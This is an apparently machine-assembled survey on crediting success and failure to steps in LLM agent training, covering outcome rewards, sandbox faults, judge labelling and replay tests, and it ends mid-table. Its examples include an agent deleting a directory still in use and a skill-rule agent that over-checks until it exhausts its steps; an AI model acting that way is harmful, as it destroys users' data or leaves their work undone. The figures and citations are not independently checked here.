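The result of a run is often much easier to check than its cause, and luck tends to even out over many attempts. Suppose strategy A succeeds 80% of the time when everything works, and strategy B 60%. If an outage ruins one attempt in five whichever strategy the agent uses, the success rates fall to 64% and 48%. A still succeeds more often, so training will favour it even if nobody knows about the outages.

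The outages slow learning down. They raise the number of times the trainer must try each strategy from about 40 to about 75 before the expected difference between A and B is twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error).

Collecting more attempts doesn't correct a judge's bias. If a judge regularly misses early mistakes and attributes failures to the later steps that follow from them, an agent trained on its labels will learn the same wrong lesson from 10,000 attempts as from 100. This persistent bias is the best argument for learning from outcomes alone.

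### How a final score trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its results. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues describe the simplest version in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which credits each action with everything that happens after it. Training makes the action more or less likely in proportion to the result minus a baseline, the result expected before the action. If an agent normally succeeds 70% of the time, a success counts as 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and a failure as 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

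A common method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The agent makes a group of attempts, and attempt i receives the group-relative advantage

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R_i is the attempt's reward. In the standard version, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not.

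Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It follows a good plan in six attempts, but a server outage ruins two of them. In the other two attempts, it follows a bad plan and fails. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success gets a normalized score of +1 and each failure gets −1. The two failures caused by the outage get the same penalty as the two caused by the bad plan.

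If the trainer removes the two attempts that the outage ruined, the mean rises to 0.67 and the standard deviation falls to 0.47.

| Attempts | Number | Advantage with all eight | Advantage without the outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, success | 4 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Good plan, outage | 2 | −1 | Removed |
| Bad plan, failure | 2 | −1 | −1.41 |

Even if the trainer removes nothing, the good plan's advantages add up to 4 − 2 = +2, compared with −2 for the bad plan. After the removal, the totals are about +2.83 and −2.83. The outages therefore weaken the lesson by about 30% but don't reverse it.

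A single group of attempts can still mislead training. Suppose four of a group's eight attempts follow a good plan and four follow a bad one. If outages ruin three of the attempts that follow the good plan, and two that follow the bad plan happen to work, training will favour the bad plan. Later groups will probably correct this. An outage that ruins all eight attempts does no harm, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

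### Removing obvious faults

Some teams that train on outcomes also use simple rules to remove a few failures, without asking a judge what caused them. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), training leaves removed attempts out of the group's statistics, as in the example, and drops groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. The software in *Rufus-Air* (2026) records why each attempt ended, so that the trainer can distinguish a completed task from an exhausted budget or an execution failure.

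*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) ignores attempts that fail because of temporary trouble with the network or the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent works. But it gives zero reward to attempts that time out, run out of memory or produce output the software can't read.

A timeout isn't always the agent's fault. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, nearly full disks slowed the sandboxes so much that 6–7% of attempts timed out. A rule that gives every timeout zero reward would have counted all of these as failures by the agent.

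KAT-Coder's developers ran into trouble relying on averages. Training often crashed or improved slowly, and at first they blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. When they checked a sample of early attempts, about 16% had at least one sandbox fault. One bug corrupted the test results of 6–7% of attempts, in effect reversing their rewards. After they fixed these faults, the rate of wrong feedback fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. They also changed other things between versions, so the fixes may not explain all of the improvement.

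Rules can also excuse failures that the agent caused. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes training agents that write Python code to act in a simulator. The training procedure replaces failed attempts whose text exceeds one million tokens, because they fill the computer's memory and the agent learns little from them. Attempts often grow that long because of the agent's own choices, so the rule may spare the agent a penalty it deserves.

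### Separating skill from luck

The success probability V(h) can fall because the agent chose badly or because the environment responded badly. To separate the two, define

Q(h,a) = Pr(Y = 1 | h, a, π)

This is the chance that the agent π will succeed once it has chosen action a at history h, but before the environment has responded. V(h) is the average of Q(h,a) over the actions the agent might choose, weighted by how often it chooses them. If h′ is the history after the environment's response, then

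V(h′) − V(h) = [Q(h,a) − V(h)] + [V(h′) − Q(h,a)]

The first bracket is the agent's part of the change and the second is the environment's.

Suppose V(h) is 0.7 and the run then fails, so V(h′) is 0. If Q(h,a) was 0.7, the action was as good as the agent's average choice, and the environment accounts for the whole loss of 0.7. If Q(h,a) was 0.2, the agent lost 0.5 by choosing that action, and the environment accounts for the remaining 0.2.

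This split comes from *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024), which treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player called "nature". In one example, two people buy lottery tickets and only one wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected value, so the difference in results is due to nature. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the final result of any run equals its expected value at the start plus all the agent's and nature's parts. If a run starts with a success probability of 0.8 and fails, the parts add up to −0.8.

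In a deterministic environment, chance contributes nothing to changes in V, so Shen and colleagues could treat a drop in V there as a measure of the agent's action.

Pan and Schölkopf tested the idea on five small arcade-style games. They compared versions of a learning method that estimated both parts, only the agent's part, or neither. When the games had no randomness, estimating only the agent's part worked about as well as estimating both, and either worked better than estimating neither. When the games had randomness, estimating both parts worked best, followed by estimating only the agent's part.

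To apply the split to a language-model agent, a trainer needs to know more than the final result. Q(h,a) is an average over the environment's possible responses:

Q(h,a) = Σ Pr(h′ | h, a) V(h′)

Suppose a service works 90% of the time and is down the other 10%. The agent succeeds with probability 0.75 when the service works and 0.25 when it is down. Then Q(h,a) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. To calculate this, the trainer has to know how likely each response from the service is and how likely the agent is to succeed after it.

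The probabilities of the responses are usually unknown, so Pan and Schölkopf trained an additional network to approximate them. They name this step as a limitation of their method. Approximating the probabilities would be much harder with a language-model agent, because a tool can return almost any text. An engineer may know from the logs how often a server is down, but is unlikely to know how often a search engine returns a misleading page. The trainer would also have to estimate V after each response, for example by restarting the agent many times.

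The answer also depends on how Q treats facts hidden from the agent. Suppose 95% of directories that look like "export_cache" are safe to delete, but this one isn't. If Q averages over all directories that look the same, deletion has a Q of 0.95, and the failure counts almost entirely as bad luck. If a researcher instead estimates Q by repeating the deletion on copies of this server, every attempt fails and Q is 0. Training should use the first figure, because the agent can base its decision only on what it can see. But that figure counts both missing facts and outages as luck, so an engineer can't use it to tell which of the two to fix.

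### Using what became known later

Mesnard and colleagues separate skill from luck without predicting how the environment might respond. In their example, Alice plays badly in a soccer game, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If Alice learns only from the result, she will repeat her mistakes. If the baseline takes Megan's skill into account, a win is already expected, so Alice's actions get little credit for it.

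A server log could serve the same purpose for an agent. Suppose the server is down during 25% of attempts, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time when the server is up and never when it is down. The ordinary baseline is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so a failure during an outage counts as −0.6. A baseline that uses the log is 0 during an outage and 0.8 otherwise, so a failure during an outage counts as 0 and any other failure as −0.8.

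Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline that uses later information doesn't bias learning and never makes the advantages noisier, as long as that information is independent of the agent's action, given the history so far. If the information reveals which action the agent took, the baseline can include the action's effect. Every result then looks like luck and the agent learns nothing, which the paper compares to learned helplessness.

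They tested this in a simple game in which the agent had to choose a number that matched one it had seen. As they added more random noise to the rewards, the ordinary method performed much worse, while theirs was generally unaffected. With very little noise, their method lost some performance because its hindsight information wasn't fully independent of the action, so the method attributed part of the agent's own success to chance.

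KAT-Coder's training also uses hindsight. The network that estimates V receives later steps and test results, and may receive the final result too. These inputs depend on the agent's actions, so they don't meet Mesnard and colleagues' condition. A network that copied the final result would predict every success and failure, leaving nothing to credit to the agent's actions.

Another of Mesnard and colleagues' experiments shows how long luck can take to average out. An agent had to pick up a key, collect apples in a second room, and then use the key to open a door for a small reward. When each apple was always worth 1, the ordinary method solved the game perfectly. When the apples were worth either 1 or 10, at random in each game, it needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. The new method reached that level much faster.

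Language models start with far more knowledge than this game-playing agent, so they need far fewer attempts, but they may get very few. In one project, an agent had 720 attempts in total, 12 at each of 12 tasks in each of five rounds of training.

### Protecting the steps that corrected an error

In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to analyse satellite data by writing Python code. Their method tries to learn more from each attempt by treating some steps differently from the rest.

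A successful attempt earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for each step and 0.25 for each error. A failed attempt starts at −1 and earns up to 1.45 points for progress, such as finding the right tools and passing the right data between them.

With these deductions, a successful attempt can receive a large penalty. Suppose 11 of 12 attempts succeed in 10 steps without errors, earning 9 points each. The twelfth makes four errors, corrects them and succeeds after 20 steps, earning 7 points. The group mean is 8.83 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the twelfth attempt has an advantage of about −3.3. GRPO would apply this penalty to every step of the attempt, including those that corrected the errors, which could teach the agent to give up after a mistake.

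Ouyang and colleagues prevent this by setting the advantage of some steps to zero. If a successful attempt scores below the group average, the steps after its last error receive no penalty. If it scores above the average, the steps that produced errors receive no reward. All other steps keep the advantage of the whole attempt.

The researchers tested several versions on 176 tasks that they hadn't used for training. Every version started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from examples.

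| Training | Tasks solved | Steps with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Final result only | 58.5% | 10.3% |
| Final result, with protected steps | 61.9% | 8.0% |
| Detailed score, without protected steps | 63.1% | 7.7% |
| Detailed score, with protected steps | 65.9% | 6.1% |

The final result alone produced 17.0 of the 24.4 points of improvement, or about 70%. With the detailed score, protecting steps added 2.8 points, a difference of about five tasks that could be partly due to chance.

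The rule also added 3.4 points when the score used only the final result, but that gain can't have come from protecting successful corrections. When every success gets the same score and every failure gets a lower one, a successful attempt never scores below the group average, so only the part of the rule that stops errors from earning a reward could apply. Successful corrections need protection in this method only because the detailed score deducts points for steps and errors.

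The method doesn't need a judge, because the software detects errors automatically. But it also counts errors that occur inside a tool, so a broken tool can look like a mistake by the agent. The protection applies only to attempts that succeed, so if an outage ruins an attempt and its score is below the group average, the steps that corrected earlier errors get the full penalty.

### Adding judgements of single steps

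Wang and colleagues argue that a final result gives too little guidance when an attempt has many steps. They therefore combine it with the judge's opinion of each step:

step reward = O + λ × (average of three judgements)

Here O is +1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, each judgement is +1 (approval) or −1 (rejection), and λ is the weight given to the judgements. With λ = 1, a step in a failed attempt gets −1 + 1/3 = −0.67 if two of its three judgements are approvals, and −2 if all three are rejections.

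Wang and colleagues found that this reward trained better agents than one based on the final result alone, in both ALFWorld and the computer tasks. The weight of the judgements also affected the results in ALFWorld, where agents solved 48.0% of tasks with λ = 1/4, 54.1% with λ = 1 and 53.3% with λ = 4.

Surprisingly, the judgements helped in ALFWorld even though the judge was initially so unreliable there. One reason may be that with λ = 1 the judgements can cancel out the final result but can't outweigh it. The researchers also trained the judge on its own judgements and the outcomes of the agent's attempts. In the full system, which also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks, the judge's accuracy in ALFWorld rose from 47.0% to 56.4%.

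These findings are evidence against training on the final result alone, but not evidence that training needs cause labels. The judge decides whether a step made progress, not why the attempt failed. If an outage ruins an attempt, the judge can still approve the sound steps before it without knowing about the outage.

### When luck evens out

Learning from outcomes favours the strategy that succeeds most often in the training environment, with whatever faults that environment has. If the faults are equally likely whatever the agent does, the same strategy will also be best in an environment without them. Strategy A kept its lead over strategy B because the outage ruined a fifth of the attempts at each. Mesnard and colleagues' proof requires a similar independence between the agent's action and the information used to judge how lucky it was. If only the better strategy uses the server that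 keeps failing, more attempts may make training favour the worse strategy more strongly.

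## Do diagnoses read from the record find the cause?

Three of the four approaches depend on a judge who reads the record of a failed run. The judge can easily spot an error message but may miss the cause of the failure, because a wrong idea that the agent adopted twenty steps earlier may look like ordinary work.

Researchers can check a diagnosis with replay, which means restarting the agent from different points in the run and counting how often it still succeeds. If a judge blames step 30 but the agent almost never succeeds when restarted from step 12 or later, failure was already almost certain well before step 30.

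### Measuring where the agent lost the task

Shen and colleagues ran this check on a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in open-source software, each with tests that show whether the agent has solved it. The agent had up to 100 steps per task. For each failed run, the researchers plotted the success probability V(h) in five stages:

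1. They re-ran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the task's environment and compared each output with the original. If anything differed apart from details such as timestamps, they discarded the run.
2. They saved a copy of the environment at the start, every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.
3. To estimate V, they restarted the agent eight times from each saved copy, with its original history and its remaining steps.
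4. Where V fell by at least 0.25 between two saved copies, they tested points in between to narrow the fall down to a single step. They then aimed for 32 restarts on each side of the largest fall.
5. They made at least 16 restarts just before and 16 just after each step that a judge had blamed, to see whether V fell there.

The decisive step in this study is the one with the largest drop in V, measured as V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). The point of no return is the first step from which V stays close to zero for the rest of the run, meaning that the researchers could be 95% confident it was no higher than 0.15. A step meets this threshold if all 24 restarts from it fail, but not if even one succeeds. A better agent might still recover from the point of no return, because V describes only the agent that made the run.

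In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Of 32 restarts from just after step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6 the agent decided that the bug was in a different part of the code and searched for the relevant file. None of the 32 restarts from just after that step succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong idea. Three of the four judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

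### Where the judges' labels fell

The main study covers 47 failed runs and used 15,576 restarts. The four judges, all OpenAI models, received the instructions that Rahman and colleagues wrote for Traverse, which ask for the first mistake and allow the answer "no mistake". The judges answered "no mistake" 26 times and blamed a step 162 times. V didn't fall at 107 of those 162 steps. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, and 43 named a step after the point of no return.

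The researchers also mixed in ten successful runs without telling the judges. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background each labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

| Judge | Labels where V didn't fall | Decisive step named | Successful runs with a reported mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 of 46 | 3 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 46 | 3 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
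| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 36 | 1 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 26 of 34 | 0 of 47 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 12 measured | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 5 of 10 measured | 2 of 30 | 1 of 10 |

The human rarely found fault with a successful run but was hardly better at finding the decisive step. This comparison is rough because it uses only one human and ten measured labels.

Agents make mistakes even in runs that succeed, so a mistake reported in a successful run may be real. But the instructions ask only for mistakes that contributed to a wrong outcome, and these runs succeeded. The researchers didn't measure V in the successful runs, so nobody knows whether the agent's chances fell at those steps and then recovered.

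Some of these figures make the judges look worse than they are. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a true fall in V from 0.5 to 0.4 would show up as no fall about a third of the time. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. Even a perfect judge would therefore match the measured step only about 28% of the time, though that is still far more often than the judges' 4%.

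A more forgiving measure is how much of the total loss in V occurred within one step of the judge's answer. With the two GPT-6 models as judges, it was 16%, compared with 4% for a step picked at random. So their labels contain a little information about where the agent lost the task.

V also misses some mistakes worth fixing, because it compares each action with what the agent usually does at that point. Suppose that 19 times out of 20, an agent at a certain point deletes a directory still in use, and every such run fails. V is then at most 0.05 before the deletion, so the deletion can lower it by at most 0.05, even if leaving the directory alone would have let the run succeed. A judge who blamed the deletion would be right about what to fix, but the label would have almost no value by this measure.

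The study leaves out the failures that the agent repeats most reliably. It used only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so that V had room to fall. Across all 150 tasks, the agent failed about 380 times, and about 280 of those failures were on tasks it solved once or never.

### Sudden and gradual loss

Asking a judge for one step makes sense only if the agent lost the task at one step. To see how often that happens, Shen and colleagues calculated how concentrated each loss was:

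C = largest drop in V / sum of all drops in V

If V falls by 0.6 at one step and by 0.1 at two others, C is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The researchers call a loss sudden if C is at least 0.5. By that rule, 17 of the 47 failures were sudden and 30 were gradual.

In one gradual failure, the agent was working on SymPy, a program for algebra, and wrongly suspected one function of causing the bug. V drifted down from 0.75 at step 5 to the point of no return at step 28. Two judges blamed step 7, where the agent first suspected the function, and the other two blamed step 34, where it changed the code because of that suspicion. Step 7 is the more useful answer because the agent could still have recovered from there, but no single step accounts for more than a fifth of the loss in V.

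Some failures contain no wrong action. In the customer-service runs used in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), most failures are omissions, in which the agent stops before finishing the task.

The decisive step tends to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, compared with 31% of the steps that judges blamed. This supports the suspicion that judges notice a wrong idea when the agent acts on it, after the decisive step has already happened.

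### Restarting at the right moment

If a label shows where a run went wrong, an operator should be able to use it to decide when to abandon the run and start again. A new attempt has fewer steps left, so the decision depends on two probabilities. Write R(b) for the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within b steps. Shen and colleagues restart at the first step t where

R(100 − t) − V(h_t) ≥ 0.10

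For example, if a fresh attempt with 90 steps left has a 45% chance of succeeding and the current run has a 25% chance, starting again is worth it.

The researchers calculated from the measured curves that this rule would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the judges' labels would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. On failed runs, the judges' labels often fell too late in the run for a new attempt to finish. The two GPT-6 models would also have stopped most of the runs that were going to succeed.

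The comparison is biased towards the measured rule. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that their rule would never interrupt a successful run, but they penalised each judge for the successful runs it had faulted. An operator also could not use the rule today, because it needs V, which takes hundreds of restarts to measure. The result shows how useful an accurate estimate of V would be if it took little compute.

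They then tested real restarts. For 30 runs in which the rule called for a restart, they started eight new attempts with the number of steps that remained. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% estimate may be slightly too low, because the rule selects steps where the estimate of V happens to be low. They didn't test real restarts at the steps the judges labeled.

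The results for the labels also held for a second agent, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Over 60 failed runs and 20,720 restarts, V didn't fall at 63% of the labelled steps, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. The measured rule gained only 0.05 with this agent, while restarting at the labels lost 0.03 to 0.13. More than half of the second agent's restarts ran out of steps, so its curves partly reflect the shrinking step budget rather than bad decisions.

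Both agents come from the same family of models, and OpenAI made all four main judges. Some SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions, which would make V too low, but the agent had passed each of these tasks at least twice. The environments had no network connection, and the researchers discarded runs whose outputs varied, so outages can't explain the falls in V. In an ordinary environment, chance events would cause some of the falls. The study also tests only which step judges blame, and a judge might name the wrong step but still correctly say that the agent lacked a fact.

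### Correcting a step and running it again

A V-curve takes about 331 restarts per failed run, 55 of them to check the judges' labels. Testing one suspected cause takes only a few restarts. The investigator changes the suspect step, lets the agent continue from there, and sees whether it now succeeds.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this for teams of agents. GPT-4o first splits the record into separate attempts, each beginning when the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, it identifies a suspect step and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction from the lead agent to another agent. The system then restores the state before that step, applies the correction and continues from there. It does this three times for each correction.

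A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and, in at least two, the agents carry out the correction but make little progress. If the agents don't carry out the correction, the result is usually inconclusive. The table shows the results for Magentic-One, the web-browsing team from Who&When.

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
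|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Of the diagnoses GPT-4o made from the record that got a clear verdict, the reruns confirmed 49 and refuted 46. In one refuted case, GPT-4o wrote that the browsing agent had failed to find a file that the agent had already opened. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. A rerun can also refute a correct diagnosis, because GPT-4o may have found the right fault but written a bad correction for it.

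Individual reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on both sets of Who&When tasks and 27.5% on the easier GAIA tasks. With a different team of agents solving mathematics problems, 49.0% succeeded. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two others in which the model criticises its final answer, and neither of those turned any of 26 failed runs into a success. They didn't compare it with simply rerunning the agents from the same step, so some of the successes may have been due to chance.

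They also reviewed 29 of the original Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain, usually because the run contained several attempts with different mistakes. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Some apparent judging errors on such benchmarks therefore come from the labels.

*DoVer* ends with the test result, while *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve the diagnosis. *REFLECT* deals with silent failures, where the agent makes a mistake without any error message. It names a suspect step, replays the run with a correction based on that diagnosis, and compares the two outcomes before giving its final answer. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judge, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. These scores show that replay helps a judge find the location a benchmark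 counts as correct, which is a weaker result than repairing more runs.

### Ruling out luck

An agent may succeed after a correction simply because it got another try. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents fixed their error 78.7% of the time after a correct hint, 46.3% after a placebo hint with no useful content, and 35.6% with no hint. About a quarter of the correct hint's apparent benefit therefore did not come from its content.

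One precaution is to require a repair to work more than once. *VERSE* (2026), a method for improving the software around coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task. An agent that would succeed 28% of the time without any repair would pass both replays by chance only about 8% of the time.

A more direct solution is to replay the original action as well. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated online shop, where worker agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, knowing that it failed, and names one step and one action to put in its place. The worker then continues five times from the new action and five times from its original one:

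causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

In one run, the worker sent an incomplete email to a customer at step 43. Seven models each proposed a better email. All five continuations succeeded with the new email, compared with one of five with the original, so each model scored 80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of the five continuations succeeded with its change, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60.

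Across 62 failures, the 13 models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points on average, and the differences were too small to rank the models reliably. Restarting the worker at a random step without changing anything succeeded 27.7% of the time, so many useless diagnoses would have looked good without the second set of reruns.

Judges do much better in these results than in the V-curves, for several likely reasons. Canale and Soulis used only failures that the workers tended to repeat, which the V-curve study left out. They also told the diagnosing models that the run had failed. The tasks have clear rules, such as how much compensation is due for a late delivery, so a model can often work out the right action from the record. A coding agent's wrong idea about a bug may be harder to correct in one step. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) found a similar difference when it gave agents hints based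 on diagnoses and let them try again. On Tau2Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the hints worked better than a general instruction to retry, but on SWE-bench the best of them solved only one extra task.

The tendency to find fault with good runs depends on the task too. In a second test, models watched the shop's workers live, without knowing how a run would end, and could replace one action before the worker did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in during 3 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, although it had reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful coding runs. It repaired less when watching live (30.6 points) than when reading afterwards (45.2), while three other models showed no clear difference between the two.

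Agreement with a label was a poor guide to which models could repair a run. GPT-6 Astra agreed with most other models' choice of step more often than any rival did, but it ranked eighth at repair. Canale and Soulis also cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step matches the labels in some collections 67–96% of the time. When they made GPT-6.1 Sol correct only the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. A judge could therefore match most of the labels in those collections and still be little help to an engineer trying to repair a run.

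An engineer who wants to fix a system seems best served by diagnosing the failure from the record and then testing that diagnosis. The test needs about ten reruns, and the judge only has to be right often enough to make the reruns worthwhile.

### Which causes a replay can test

Missing context is the easiest of the four causes to test, because the investigator only has to supply the missing fact and let the agent continue. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does this with agents that answer questions by searching, replacing the evidence or the search query at a single step. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) replays coding runs until just before the agent submits its work, sends a message correcting a false claim the agent has made, and checks whether the defect disappears from the code. In the simulated shop, making the worker read something it had skipped raised its success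 rate by 41.1 points on average.

How the investigator supplies the fact can reverse the result. Pakhomov and colleagues restored 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event, and measured the share of the next few entries that were correct. This share was 66% after a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a note with no content. When the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan. An investigator who corrects the record but not the environment could wrongly conclude that the error did no harm.

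To test for a flawed plan, the investigator replaces the plan and leaves the facts unchanged, as *DoVer* does with some of its corrections. The test works only if the agents can carry out the new plan. In one inconclusive run, the correction required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, they could repair three previously inconclusive runs.

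External factors call for the opposite test, in which the agent's actions stay the same and the conditions change. *DiagEval* (2026) does something close to this with agents that test software by clicking through it. When such an agent reports that a feature doesn't work, the software may be broken or the agent may have used it wrongly. Extra checks after each negative report cut false alarms from 114 to 62 on one collection, but also overturned about 11% of the correct reports. Timing also matters, since an agent restarted after a server outage ends may succeed because the server is back, whatever mistakes it made earlier.

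Underestimated risk is the hardest cause to test by replay. Every restored copy of a server contains the same hidden facts, so repeating the deletion of "export_cache" can't show whether the agent's 95% confidence was reasonable. To test that, an investigator would need many servers that look the same to the agent but differ in what depends on the directory. Replaying the original run can show only whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known how likely failure was and how much harm it would do. None of these studies ran either test.

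### Actions that nobody can repeat

Most records don't allow an exact replay. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When records, which contain the agents' messages but not the state of the system, so they had to collect new failures. Even in isolated copies of software projects, Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed things like random tokens or lists in a changing order. If a company rents its model from a provider, the provider may also have changed the model since the failure.

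*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't blame part of an agent's history for a failure until they have run the agent with that part changed. This standard is reasonable for a scientific claim but too strict for a company responding to a failure that involved a sent email or a completed payment, which nobody can take back and try again.

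Such a company can still test parts of the explanation. In the disk-space failure, suppose the agent deleted "export_cache" and no backup exists. The agent had only read data before the deletion, so an investigator can give it the recorded history up to that point, add the report program's settings, and see whether it still chooses to delete the directory. This tests the decision without touching a server, much as ContextEvo samples an agent's next action from edited text. The investigator can separately test whether the deletion stopped the report, using a substitute directory on a spare machine.

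If neither test is possible, the diagnosis remains a hypothesis, and the investigator should record it as one and keep it out of any training data. For future runs, the harness can save a copy of the environment before each irreversible action. This takes engineering work, as Ma and colleagues found with both of their systems, but after a deletion an investigator could restore the directory and test the decision and its consequences together.

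## When a fault in the environment counts against a correct strategy

Shen and colleagues measured success probability in environments without a network connection, so a server outage could not interrupt a run. Most agents lack this protection. A full disk, a wrong time limit or a bad test can also make a sound decision end in failure, and an agent that learns from the result may then stop making that decision.

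### Random faults and faults that hit one strategy

Suppose strategies A and B from the earlier example, which succeed in 80% and 60% of runs when everything works, are two ways of freeing disk space. Strategy A checks which programs use a directory before deleting it. Strategy B chooses what to delete by file age, which is quicker.

A random fault that ruins 10% of all runs leaves A ahead. But suppose the harness's time limit is too low. A's checks take time, so 30% of its runs hit the limit, while B always finishes before it.

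| Condition | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 80% | 60% |
| 10% of all runs lost at random | 0.9 × 80% = 72% | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| 30% of A's runs lost to the time limit | 0.7 × 80% = 56% | 60% |

An agent that learns only from results will now prefer B, and more data makes the problem worse. B would be ahead about 72% of the time after 100 runs of each strategy, and about 97% of the time after 1,000 runs of each.

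Careful strategies are especially likely to hit such limits, because checking takes extra steps. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, studied agents that improve by writing themselves rules, or skills, based on past runs. One agent's rules required it to list every worksheet and compare the file's layout with the task before changing anything. The agent finished a spreadsheet task in 13 steps. When the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the request, it used all 40 of its allowed steps and never submitted an answer, although an agent without rules solved the same altered task. Only six of the 21 tasks that the agent lost when the researchers added distractions ended at a limit.

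### If the same fault occurs in use

B may still be the right choice. If the company's own servers enforce the same time limit, an agent in use will succeed 56% of the time with A and 60% with B. Excusing A's timeouts because A would have worked with more time prepares the agent for conditions it won't meet, which makes it fragile. Penalizing the timeouts also encourages the agent to find a better strategy, such as a version of A that checks only the largest directories.

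The argument holds if the fault is about as common in use as in training. If the limit cuts off a share s of A's runs in use, A succeeds in 0.8(1 − s) of all its runs, so it beats B as long as s is below 0.25. At s = 0.05, A would succeed 76% of the time, and an agent that had learned B would succeed less often.

Some faults are specific to the training system, such as the nearly full disks that slowed KAT-Coder's sandboxes. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, freeing disk space cut the share of runs lost to timeouts to below 1%. A customer's machine is unlikely to have the same fault, so an agent gains little by adapting to it.

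The agent also has to choose between A and B partly because the limit is hidden from it. If 30% of runs have the short limit and the agent can see which ones, it can follow B in those and A in the rest. It would then succeed in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74% of runs, which is better than following either strategy in every run.

Leaving faults in the training environment doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to cope with them. Yu and colleagues tested this on spreadsheet tasks with ACE, a method that collects an agent's rules in a playbook. When the test requests contained irrelevant remarks, agents that had learned from clean runs solved 77.5% of tasks, while those that had learned from runs with similar remarks solved 71.3%. With distracting material in the workbooks, the figures were 78.8% and 70.0%. These results come from one method on one set of tasks, and reinforcement learning might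 give a different result because it doesn't rely on written rules.

Rules that protect an agent from a fault can do harm when the fault is absent. One playbook, learned from workbooks with distracting material, included a rule to leave alone any worksheet that the task didn't name. On a task without such material, the agent found the right value but left it in a spare column instead of writing it into the main block of data. The researchers didn't rerun the task without the rule, so the rule may not have been the cause.

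### Separating the fault from the agent's response

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, separated the effect of an outage from the agent's response to it by breaking the agent's first plan while keeping the task solvable. Their test has 4,450 lookup functions and 830 questions about the contents of databases. The agent must search for suitable functions, and at least two different sets of functions lead to each answer. In one of the two conditions compared, the first function the agent tries for the task returns a message that it is unavailable and that the agent should try another.

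| Model | Correct answers, no fault | Correct answers, function disabled |
|---|---|---|
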